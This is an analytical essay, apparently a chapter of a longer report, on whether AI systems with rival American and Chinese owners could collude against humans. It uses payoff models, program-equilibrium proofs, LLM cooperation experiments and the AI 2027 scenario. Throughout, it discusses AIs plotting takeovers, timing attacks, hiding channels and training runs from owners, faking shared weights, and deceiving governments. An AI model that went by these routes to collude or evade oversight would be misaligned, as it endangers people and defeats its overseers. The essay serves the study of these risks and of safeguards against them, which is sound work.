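A calculation with invented figures shows how these considerations combine. Let full control be worth 1 to each AI and shutdown 0. An AI that reports the plot keeps running and gets a reward from its owner, worth *r* = 0.1. If all *n* parties join, the attack succeeds with probability *p* = 0.6, and success gives each an equal share of control. Each party joins with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a single defector ruins the plan.

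An AI that joins an attack gains only if the other *n* − 1 parties also join, which has probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹, and the attack then succeeds, which has probability *p*. The AI gets one share out of *n*. Joining is therefore worth *q*ⁿ⁻¹ × *p* / *n*, and is better than reporting if this exceeds *r*, the value of reporting. Suppose *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. With two parties, joining is worth 0.9 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.27, so the AI does better by joining. With five, it is worth only 0.9⁴ × 0.6 / 5 = 0.079, so reporting is better.

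| Number of parties | Value of joining if *q* = 0.9 | Joining beats reporting if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 87% |
| 5 | 0.079 | 96% |
| 6 | 0.059 | never |

With these figures, two AIs can join with little trust in each other, while five need to be almost certain of each other. This makes the American and Chinese case more worrying, because two systems might be enough. For two AIs, joining remains the better choice even when the risk of a sting is high. If there is a 50% chance that the supposed partner is really an intelligence officer, and a genuine partner would join with probability 0.9, then *q* is 0.45 and joining is worth 0.135. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the risk of a sting exceeds about 63%.

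Whether joining a plot is better than reporting it depends largely on *r*, the value of reporting. If *r* were 0.3, joining would not beat reporting for two parties, even if each were certain of the other. If *r* were 0, because owners shut down any system that confesses to plotting, joining would beat reporting for any number of parties, as long as the plot had some chance of success. An owner can therefore make a plot less attractive by promising to spare and reward systems that confess, provided the systems believe the promise.

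These values also depend on the assumption that one defector ruins the plan. If a five-party plan could survive one defector, and the defector got no share, the value of joining at *q* = 0.9 would rise from 0.079 to 0.122. Reporting would also be worth less than 0.1, since the plot might succeed anyway. A commenter on Drexler's post made a similar point about dictators, who purge their inner circles to keep them small because a plotter needs only enough supporters, and can find them more easily in a large circle.

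If the five systems are copies of one model, they may all join or all refuse. The chance that the other four join is then 0.9 instead of 0.9⁴, and joining is worth 0.108, slightly more than reporting. Drexler advised treating any number of copies as a single source of information for some purposes. If a Chinese ministry and an American company both ran Kimi, their systems would have different owners but would be close to a single party.

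The example also assumes that half the control is worth half as much as all of it. An AI whose goal took few resources might value half the control at 0.9, and joining with one partner would then be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.49. Joining would be worth less if the winners were likely to fight each other afterwards and destroy much of what they had won.

Treating *q* as fixed is probably the least realistic simplification. Each AI's willingness to join depends on its estimate of the others' willingness, which depends in turn on their estimates of it. With two parties, there are two stable results. Both join if each expects the other to join, and both report if each expects the other to report. Yudkowsky's equilibrium is one of these, but the incentives alone do not determine which one the systems would reach. He tries to explain why they would expect cooperation by suggesting that they would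 simulate each other. This explanation is less convincing for systems that have never met and whose owners keep their designs secret, although published models would be easier to simulate.

### Rival powers and the people they colonised

Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on LessWrong, thought most of this theory was unnecessary. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis (2023) points out that powerful groups often combine against weaker ones even when they hate each other. Oligarchs who fear one another still exploit the same population, and colonial powers that had long fought each other cooperated to enslave native peoples.

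Ruthenis attributes this to how quickly the parties can negotiate. Each meeting gives those present another chance to protect their interests, so a settlement gradually comes to favour whoever meets most often. The powerful understand each other well and talk frequently, whereas the weak attend few meetings and may not follow them. The settlement can therefore leave the weak out even if the powerful have no loyalty to each other.

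In Ruthenis's main example, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a tribe. They are old enemies and have no particular quarrel with the tribe, so one of its members offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet many times to discuss borders and trade. The nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in an argument. The other becomes suspicious, which makes the trap harder to set and the offer less valuable. Eventually both know about the scheme, and the intended victim makes a better offer. The two nations then settle between themselves at the tribe's expense.

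A similar argument appeared in 2022 in *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a discussion of an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, cited the Opium Wars, the Boxer Rebellion and the division of Africa as cases in which European powers shared out other people's land while fighting each other elsewhere. He asked who would be displaced next if all the AIs but one joined with people to defeat that one. He argued that AIs would be gaining power quickly, so at some point the human faction would become a burden to its own side.

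Replying to Ruthenis's post, Cannell disputed its account of colonial history, arguing that colonial powers mostly competed with and fought each other, and that native peoples took sides. The Cherokee did much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and Cannell thought their choice of allies was probably an important reason. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had actually ended up better off by playing rival powers against each other.

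Some countries kept their independence amid colonial rivalry, at least for a time. Siam, now Thailand, remained independent while Britain took Burma and France took Indochina. In 1896 the two powers agreed to keep their troops out of central Siam, which lay between their colonies. They did so without Siam, as Ruthenis would predict, but the agreement protected it. Siam still had to give up territory to both. Also in 1896, Ethiopia, armed partly with weapons from Italy's European rivals, defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa.

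Other successes ended when the rivalry that had made them possible ended. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, balanced Britain against France for about 60 years after 1701. France then gave up nearly all its territory on the North American mainland, and the Haudenosaunee lost most of their bargaining power and, over the next decades, most of their land. The Cherokee kept much of their homeland into the 1830s. By then no European power in the region could help them, and the United States expelled most of them.

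These cases suggest that a weaker party can do fairly well while the stronger ones remain rivals and it has something they cannot easily take. This gives Cannell some support, but the protection lasted only as long as those conditions did, so it would be a poor basis for a permanent relationship with systems that keep getting more capable.

The colonial comparison fits AI systems with rival owners less well than several AIs in one company. Ruthenis's argument requires the strong to communicate more easily with each other than with the weak, but an American military system exchanges information with its operators all day and may have no way of reaching its Chinese counterpart. Commercial agents are closer to the colonial case, because those from competing firms could exchange thousands of messages in the time a manager takes to read a summary. Ruthenis also thinks that superintelligences might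 reason so similarly that they could agree without communicating, but that relies on the theory the colonial example was meant to replace.

In another reply to Ruthenis, a commenter pointed out that engineers often build software services to keep no memory of earlier requests. An AI used this way might evaluate a patient's treatment, lose all record of it and then check the design of a building. It would not know who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching, and it would have little chance to negotiate with a foreign system over weeks. This safeguard, like the similar one in Drexler's architecture, does not cover agents that remember past dealings.

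Hanson doubted that AIs would naturally form a coalition against people. Kokotajlo had compared people's future position to that of horses, which lost out to humans because they could not coordinate. Hanson replied that horses had not built humans or created each one to serve a particular horse.

Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment about an imaginary island called Atlantis. Its people hire more and more Europeans after 1500 but forbid themselves to learn European languages or technology. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the economy. Kokotajlo found it implausible that the islanders would stay in control merely because the Europeans had started as servants.

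The Atlantis story is a reasonable warning about depending on workers one does not understand. But the Europeans came to Atlantis with their own interests, whereas AI systems get their goals from training that their owners control, if imperfectly. Kokotajlo accepts that building the AIs is a huge advantage, provided people either align them or limit what they can do.

### Why more owners need not mean a balance of power

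Some people expect that if many companies and governments have advanced AI, a balance of power will prevent anyone from bringing down civilisation. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagrees in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022). He argues that if AIs as a group have goals different from people's and are willing to coordinate, whether they could bring down civilisation depends on their total number and resources compared with people's, not on how many owners they have.

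Karnofsky roughly estimates how large that number could be. Suppose training the first AI able to do most human intellectual work takes 10³⁰ operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year each. Those copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population of 5 billion, before they had earned any money to buy more chips.

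If five owners each had a fifth of those copies, each would control 60 million. If one owner's copies rebelled alone, they would face the other 240 million as well as the human population. If all five groups rebelled together, people would face all 300 million. Both the hope of a balance and Karnofsky's answer to it therefore depend on whether the groups would coordinate. Karnofsky assumes they would, in order to ask what would happen next. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticises Karnofsky's essay for assuming such fluid coordination across a whole population of AIs.

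Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could open email accounts and write to each other, but says little else about how they would coordinate. Email might work for commercial agents with internet access, but not for an air-gapped system. When a reader asked whether AIs would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people, Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer. He thought this was at least reasonably likely if developers made all the AIs by very similar methods.

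Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* includes "AI checks and balances" among the approaches that might work. Some AI systems would criticise and supervise others, much as in Drexler's architecture.

Even a balance among AIs might not protect people. A book by the Foresight Institute expects varied AIs to restrain each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the book, raises the possibility that AIs would respect checks and balances among themselves but treat humans as an unchecked government would. Similarly, Britain and France often kept each other from dominating a region, but their colonial subjects had little say in how either ruled.

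### Striking early and alone

The arguments so far mostly depend on an AI having time to look for partners. Another argument is that AIs would fight a battle royale because each one endangers the rest. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips cannot share it indefinitely with one that wants pencils. It even has reason to fear its own next version, because developers may give that version a different goal. It will also face more rivals the longer it waits.

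Let *P* be an AI's chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and let *N* be the number of AIs competing for control, including itself. If they all have an equal chance in the fight that follows, its overall chance of ending up in control is *P* / *N*. Waiting raises *P*, because the AI gathers knowledge and resources, but it also raises *N*. Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year. The best time to attack then depends on how fast the rivals multiply:

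| Years of waiting | Chance of defeating humanity | Overall chance if AIs increase by half each year | Overall chance if AIs triple each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.8% | 0.44% |
| 4 | 16% | 3.2% | 0.20% |
| 6 | 64% | 5.6% | 0.09% |

If the number of AIs grows slowly, each one should wait until it is almost certain to defeat humanity, but if the number grows fast, it should attack at once, even with only a 1% chance of winning. The AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early, so people might see a series of clumsy, failed attacks long before a capable system attacked. Those failures would warn owners and give them time to respond.

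A group of AIs that pooled their knowledge might raise *P* faster than *N* grew, and could then wait. But its members would still be planning to fight each other later, and each would worry about being attacked first. The argument's example uses two AIs and invented chances of final victory. If both wait, each has a 50% chance. If one attacks while the other waits, the attacker has a 51% chance and the victim 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance.

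Attacking is then better whatever the other AI does, since it raises an AI's chance of getting what it wants from 50% to 51% if the other waits, and from 10% to 20% if the other attacks. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result here depends on a single percentage point. If waiting together gave each AI a 52% chance, perhaps because they had agreed to share control, neither would gain by attacking as long as it trusted the other to wait.

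The same rivalry might also lead AIs to side with humans. If one AI came close to victory, the others would have an urgent reason to stop it and might help people do so. An AI that planned to gain people's trust would also benefit from informing on its competitors.

If the argument is right, a joint attack by rival owners' systems is less likely, but an attack by one side's system is more likely. The prospect of being replaced by a new version adds to the pressure to act soon. A misaligned version of Kimi that wanted to act before Moonshot's next major release would have only months to find an American partner and learn whether to trust it. But an open-weight version would have less reason to hurry, because it would still be available on other people's machines after its developer released a newer one.

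The weakest assumption in the battle royale argument is that only one goal can win. Critics replied that an AI that wanted red paperclips and one that wanted blue could agree to make purple ones, or to divide the universe in proportion to their strength, say 70 to 30. Both AIs would then avoid the damage of a war and the risk of losing everything. Defenders answered that a contract cannot guarantee peace between two superpowers, because each would keep scheming for a larger share and expect the other to do the same.

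## How two distrustful AIs could make a binding deal or merge

The inability of two sides to trust a contract with each other is also a standard explanation of war. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's answer to AI. Suppose two parties dispute a pot of resources worth 1, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20% of the pot. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

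Such a division always exists in this model as long as the parties agree on their chances, so a war between them needs some other cause. This is often a commitment problem, which commonly arises from a shift in power. Suppose the pot refills every year for ten years, a war's winner keeps 80% of every refill, and one party's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 10% after the first year. Fighting now is worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 to that party. If it waits, fighting will be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year, so its rival can offer it as little as that from then on. Even if it got the whole pot in the first year, its total would be only 1 + 9 × 0.08 = 1.72. It therefore attacks at once, although an equal split every year would have given each party 5. The rival would willingly promise that split today, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger.

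Goldstein argues that sudden jumps in AI capability make war between AIs and people more likely. Two AIs with rival owners have the same problem, since either owner might release a much better version next month. Some bargains also shift power themselves. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage that could be used to demand more. An AI takes a similar risk if it gives a partner its passwords in return for a later favour.

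Some theorists think AI systems could make credible promises that states cannot, because an AI system is software, which others can in principle copy, read and test. A head of state has no comparable way to prove what the government will do in ten years.

### Programs that can read each other

The simplest test is a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a plot between two AIs, cooperating would mean doing one's part and defecting would mean reporting the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

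| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Both players therefore defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a type of game in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the other's code before it chooses. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own program.

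One program that works in this game cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The threat is believable because it is in the code, which the other player has read.

This program, which researchers call CliqueBot, is so brittle that an extra space in the code makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to work out beforehand which to include. American and Chinese developers build their models separately, so their systems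 would fail the identity test unless both sides ran the same open-weight model with the same settings and instructions.

### The program that looks for a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as its proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back.

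Vladimir Slepnev first showed, in an unpublished draft, that two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This outcome is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent with that rule.

The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so statements in arithmetic can describe both. Löb's theorem says that for any statement P, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

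Call the two programs X and Y. Let A be the statement "X cooperates with Y", and B the statement "Y cooperates with X".

1. X cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true.
2. Y cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
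5. Steps 1 to 4 use only basic logic and the text of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove the statement in step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "A and B".
7. X and Y each find the proof they are looking for, and both cooperate.

A short proof of Löb's theorem shows why step 6 works, even though no earlier step shows that either program cooperates. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Write P for "A and B", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove what L states, and it can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts it can prove P. By step 4, P is then true. So if L is provable, P is true. This is what L states, so the reasoning is a proof of L. L is therefore provable, and so is P.

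The result depends on exactly what each program tries to prove. One possible program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) show in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that, by the same logic, two copies of this program find a proof of mutual defection and defect, even though its rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. If this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on its search, it cooperates and the FairBot defects, according to a proof that Duclaux and colleagues wrote and checked by computer.

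A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that two FairBots still cooperate when the length of the proofs they consider is limited, provided the limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit figure for that limit as an open problem.

### From small programs to large models

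An AI model is much harder to reason about than FairBot. The model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to use those weights to prove that it will keep its side of a plot. Two rival systems would probably have to rely on partial information about each other, such as the name of the model family or answers to test questions.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated partial information with eight simple programs. Each program received a signal about which of the eight it was facing, and cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to its partner being one it was designed to cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner that the signal removed. They also let programs that scored well become more common over time.

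When the programs required 80% confidence, every stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed a transparency of 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the type of signal, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures apply only to this small set of programs, but they suggest that rival systems might not need to understand each other completely to cooperate. An owner might leak a little information about its system without harm, but leaking slightly more could make collusion possible.

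The same paper proves that cooperation fails if each player can secretly swap its program for one that looks the same to the partner but acts differently. The players are then playing the ordinary game, in which both defect. This is a serious problem for rival AI systems. An American system could send its Chinese partner the weights of a model that keeps its promises while a different model runs on the American servers. A cryptographic hash would confirm that the partner had received a particular file, but not that the American servers were running it.

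Some servers can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. But the partner would have to trust the manufacturer, which for the most powerful chips is usually an American company. It would also have to trust that nobody with physical access to the machine had extracted the key. Even a genuine statement covers only the software loaded when it was signed. In Tennenholtz's game, the players cannot change their programs after exchanging them, but the owner of a real AI system can retrain it at any time.

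Simulation may be more practical than proof. Levine describes programs that run a copy of their opponent and do whatever the copy does. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each has a small chance of cooperating without running a simulation. If that chance is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 levels on average. The chain always ends with a program that cooperates, and the others copy it, so two such programs always cooperate.

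An AI system that had its partner's weights could do something similar by running a copy, proposing a plot to it thousands of times in different words, and counting how often the copy reported the proposal. It would not need to read the copy's goals or prove anything. Any American system with enough computing power can already test the published version of Kimi this way, although a Chinese ministry might have retrained its own version or given it secret instructions.

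But the copy might recognise the test and behave differently from the real system. Duclaux and colleagues point out that people face the same problem when they evaluate AI models. Sharing weights also endangers the system that shares them, because its partner could use the copy to search for inputs that manipulate the original.

### Language models in games with visible strategies

Until recently, programs were very bad at reading each other's code. In 2013, members of LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026).

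Language models are much better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

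The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, and let each copy read its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies wrote more programs designed to exploit or mislead, but did not score much better than their opponents. When they simulated a population in which successful types spread, the researchers found that both the honest type and the deceptive type could become stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

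The models' programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first of ten matches, then increasingly reacted to the opponent's past behaviour. Each match had ten rounds, so a program could punish a defection in the next round without reading any code. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence about a plot in which each AI has to act once and cannot retaliate.

In Glass's own game, each player writes its strategy in ordinary language. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' strategies and makes a single decision about whether the first player shares a sum of money or keeps all of it. The players then swap roles. Of nine strategies, the one that scored highest shared with every player that would share with it and with no others. Always sharing came second to last, and always keeping the money came last.

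The winning strategy was to share if the other player would share. When it met a copy of itself, both sharing and both taking were consistent with that rule. Claude chose sharing, which is the result FairBot reaches by proof. But Glass's game assumes away the hardest part of the problem, which is ensuring that players follow the strategies they publish, because the same neutral judge reads every strategy and carries it out as written. The payoffs also favour sharing, since a player gains about as much from receiving one share as it loses by giving five away.

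### Building a joint successor

Instead of relying on promises about the future, the two AIs could merge into a single system. The theory assumes that each AI has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the AI prefers. The merged system maximises a weighted sum of the two functions, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the functions and w₁ and w₂ are their weights.

The weights would depend on what each AI could get without a deal. John Nash proposed a well-known rule for this kind of bargaining, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. Suppose each AI values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so a quarter of the resources is worth half as much as all of them. If neither could get anything alone, they would split the resources equally. Now suppose the first AI has some chance of taking control by itself, worth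 0.35:

| | Neither can succeed alone | First AI might succeed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value without a deal | 0 and 0 | 0.35 and 0 |
| Share of resources | 50% and 50% | 64% and 36% |
| Value of the deal | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
| Weights in the successor | 1 to 1 | 4 to 3 |

The agreed weights mean little unless each AI knows the other's real goals. If the second AI could double every number in its utility function without being detected, the effect would be the same as doubling its weight. The result also depends on the form of the utility functions. If both AIs valued resources in direct proportion to the amount, a successor with weights of 4 to 3 would give the first AI all of them. The two would have to agree on a lottery or a fixed division instead.

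Fixed weights also fail when the parties hold different beliefs, as Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters*. In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

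A robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob gets the cake, and in between the robot cuts it in half. (At exactly one third or two thirds, two of these choices tie, but Critch and Russell show that this does not help.)

The solution is to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot then observes. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Alice now has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake, as if she had won a bet with Bob.

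American and Chinese systems would probably disagree about a lot, since their owners give them different data and intelligence reports. A merged successor might make ten observations that one parent had each given a 60% chance and the other 40%. If the parents' goals had started with equal weight, the weights would then shift to about 58 to 1 in favour of the first parent. Both parents would have accepted this risk at the start, but the loser would want to withdraw afterwards. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties must stay willing to honour such a contract once its bets are settled. The merger therefore solves the commitment problem only if the parents can no longer interfere.

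Critch and Russell wrote with human principals in mind, hoping that rival nations would share one powerful AI system instead of racing to build two. The same mathematics could describe a deal that the nations' AI systems make on their own, like the one between the fictional Agent-4 and Deep-1.

### Whether AIs could merge more easily than firms or states

Computer engineer Wei Dai argued on LessWrong in 2019 that AIs may be able to coordinate more easily and reliably than people, for example by merging into one agent with a combined utility function. People have no comparable method. When two firms merge, their managers still have careers to protect and may keep fighting over budgets for years. Merging states is even harder. Egypt and Syria formed a single country in 1958, but Syrian officers resented Egyptian control and broke it up in 1961. An AI successor could begin without such factions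 if the two original AIs handed everything to it and shut down.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes how this might work. Superintelligent systems might learn to specify their own goals exactly, which people cannot yet do for them. They could then agree to remove humans first and build the successor afterwards, so they would not have to build it under their owners' supervision. But until the successor existed, they would again be relying on a promise. The essay acknowledges that each AI might also try to sabotage the successor to favour its own goals, and suggests that cryptography might help by letting the AIs approve the successor only if it has the agreed goals.

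Dai's comparison is persuasive for AIs that control their own resources and understand their own goals. Today's systems meet neither condition. A company's board can sell its factories, but an AI model does not own the chips it runs on. No one can write down a current model's utility function, or say with confidence that it has one.

The two systems would also need somewhere to build the successor. In an American data centre, the Chinese system could not be sure that nobody had altered the training, and the American system would have the same problem in China. They might rent machines in a third country, but they would have to trust the cloud company. Computing power is less of an obstacle if they retrain an existing open-weight model. A training run of 10²² operations would take the 750 H100 chips considered earlier about nine hours, and is a ten-thousandth of the Chinese draft's threshold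 for export licences. But the AIs, like human developers, could not reliably train a chosen goal into a model or check afterwards that they had succeeded.

Whichever system handed over its resources second would also be tempted to cheat. If the American system went first, the Chinese system could keep its own resources and still benefit from a successor that partly served its goals. The builders could prevent this by having the successor give no weight to a parent's goals until that parent had handed over its share, but the owners could still take both shares back.

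More convincing proof that an AI will keep a deal also gives an owner more to notice. Short promises are easy to hide, but to test a partner's weights, an AI has to receive a large file and find servers to run it. Building a joint successor also requires a training run, which could show up as a large bill from a cloud company.

### Cooperating without any contact

In acausal coordination, a form of tacit coordination, each party cooperates because it expects a similar reasoner in the same situation to reach the same decision. This would leave no messages to intercept. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two fully rational players should cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because both would reason alike. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Barasz and colleagues quote a comparison of such players to two good students who get the same answer to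 the same sum.

Let *s* be the chance that the other player makes the same choice. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperating is worth 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1, and defecting is worth 3(1 − *s*). Cooperating is therefore better if *s* is above two thirds. If *s* is 90%, cooperating is worth 1.7 and defecting is worth 0.3.

*A Common-Sense Case* argues that superintelligent systems would meet this condition. Each situation has a best way to reason about it, and better reasoners would come closer to that way, so they would think more alike. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A plan to pretend to cooperate and then betray the rest would fail because every other system would have the same plan. People would be left out because they cannot reason in the same way and are harder to predict.

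The main objection is that similarity does not give either AI control over the other's choice, and defecting yields 1 more whatever the other does. This reasoning follows causal decision theory. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, treats one's own choice as evidence about what the other will do, as the calculation above does. Philosophers have argued for decades about which theory is right without agreeing.

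Even a system that accepts the evidential argument needs a good reason to think the other system is similar to it in this decision. The economist Ken Binmore warned players against assuming that their opponents reason as they do, because a rational player should be able to exploit those who reason badly. Two AIs might agree on 95% of exam questions and still differ on whether to betray a partner. American and Chinese developers also train their systems to be loyal to different owners, which could make the systems differ on this point.

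The AIs would also have to choose the same plan. Goldstein describes the economist Thomas Schelling's finding that people can often coordinate without communicating by picking an option that stands out. For instance, people asked to name the same positive number as everyone else tend to choose 1. Language models trained on much of the same text probably share many expectations about which options stand out. That might be enough for two systems to stop reporting certain anomalies, but an attack that depends on exact targets and times would be much harder to arrange this way.

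Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models defected at 0% similarity and cooperated every time at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Three were American (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4 and Grok 4.20) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5).

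Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time when told that the similarity was 80%, but always defected at 100%. There were only ten answers for each setting. Cooperation also fell in a similar game with more than two players. Still, Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably, so stronger models may be more open to this kind of cooperation.

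How the researchers had calculated the similarity score made little difference to the models' responses, and Gemini and Claude responded even when it was random noise. When models read another model's reasoning to judge how similar it was to them, they consistently rated it as very similar. An AI that trusts such signals could find a partner quickly, but an intelligence officer running a sting could also win its cooperation by making up a number.

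## Scenarios in which American and Chinese AIs make a deal

The theory treats contracts, mergers and mutual prediction separately, and the experiments test one small decision at a time. Only fiction follows a whole conspiracy between AI systems from first contact to the end of human control. The writer has to decide how the systems meet, what goals each has and why neither cheats, and readers can check each of those decisions, though a story isn't evidence that such a conspiracy is likely.

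An early example is *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones. A fictional North American government gives a computer called Colossus irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Guardian asks for the same, and both governments agree. The computers are soon exchanging scientific theories too fast for anyone to follow, so the two leaders cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country, and they refuse to stop the missiles until the link is restored. The leaders restore it, and the computers go on to rule the world. In the 1970 film adaptation, Colossus announces that the two have fused.

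Jones leaves out the problem of trust. The computers get along immediately and have nothing to negotiate. They also don't need a secret channel, because their owners build a channel for them.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued with Hanson about whether AIs would form a coalition, wrote it with four others. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and presented it as a forecast, not a recommendation.

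In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads the race, two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, and OpenBrain's researchers find signs of this but no proof. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. The story has two endings, one for each decision.

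In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, and American officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. Only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands what is happening, because Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two systems' goals differ somewhat, but in 2028 they agree to support each other's interests against people.

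Both systems then ask for weapons. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to build new drones and missiles, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. The rivalry that was supposed to keep the two systems apart leads each government to give its own system factories and a larger role in the armed forces.

In 2029 the AIs propose peace. Each country will replace its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which both governments expect to care about Americans and Chinese alike. International monitors watch the old systems being removed from the chips. But Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals, so they avoid fighting each other. Theorists have discussed joint successors of this kind, but here the AIs do not need to hide the training run or find the chips, because their owners supply everything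 and celebrate the result. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

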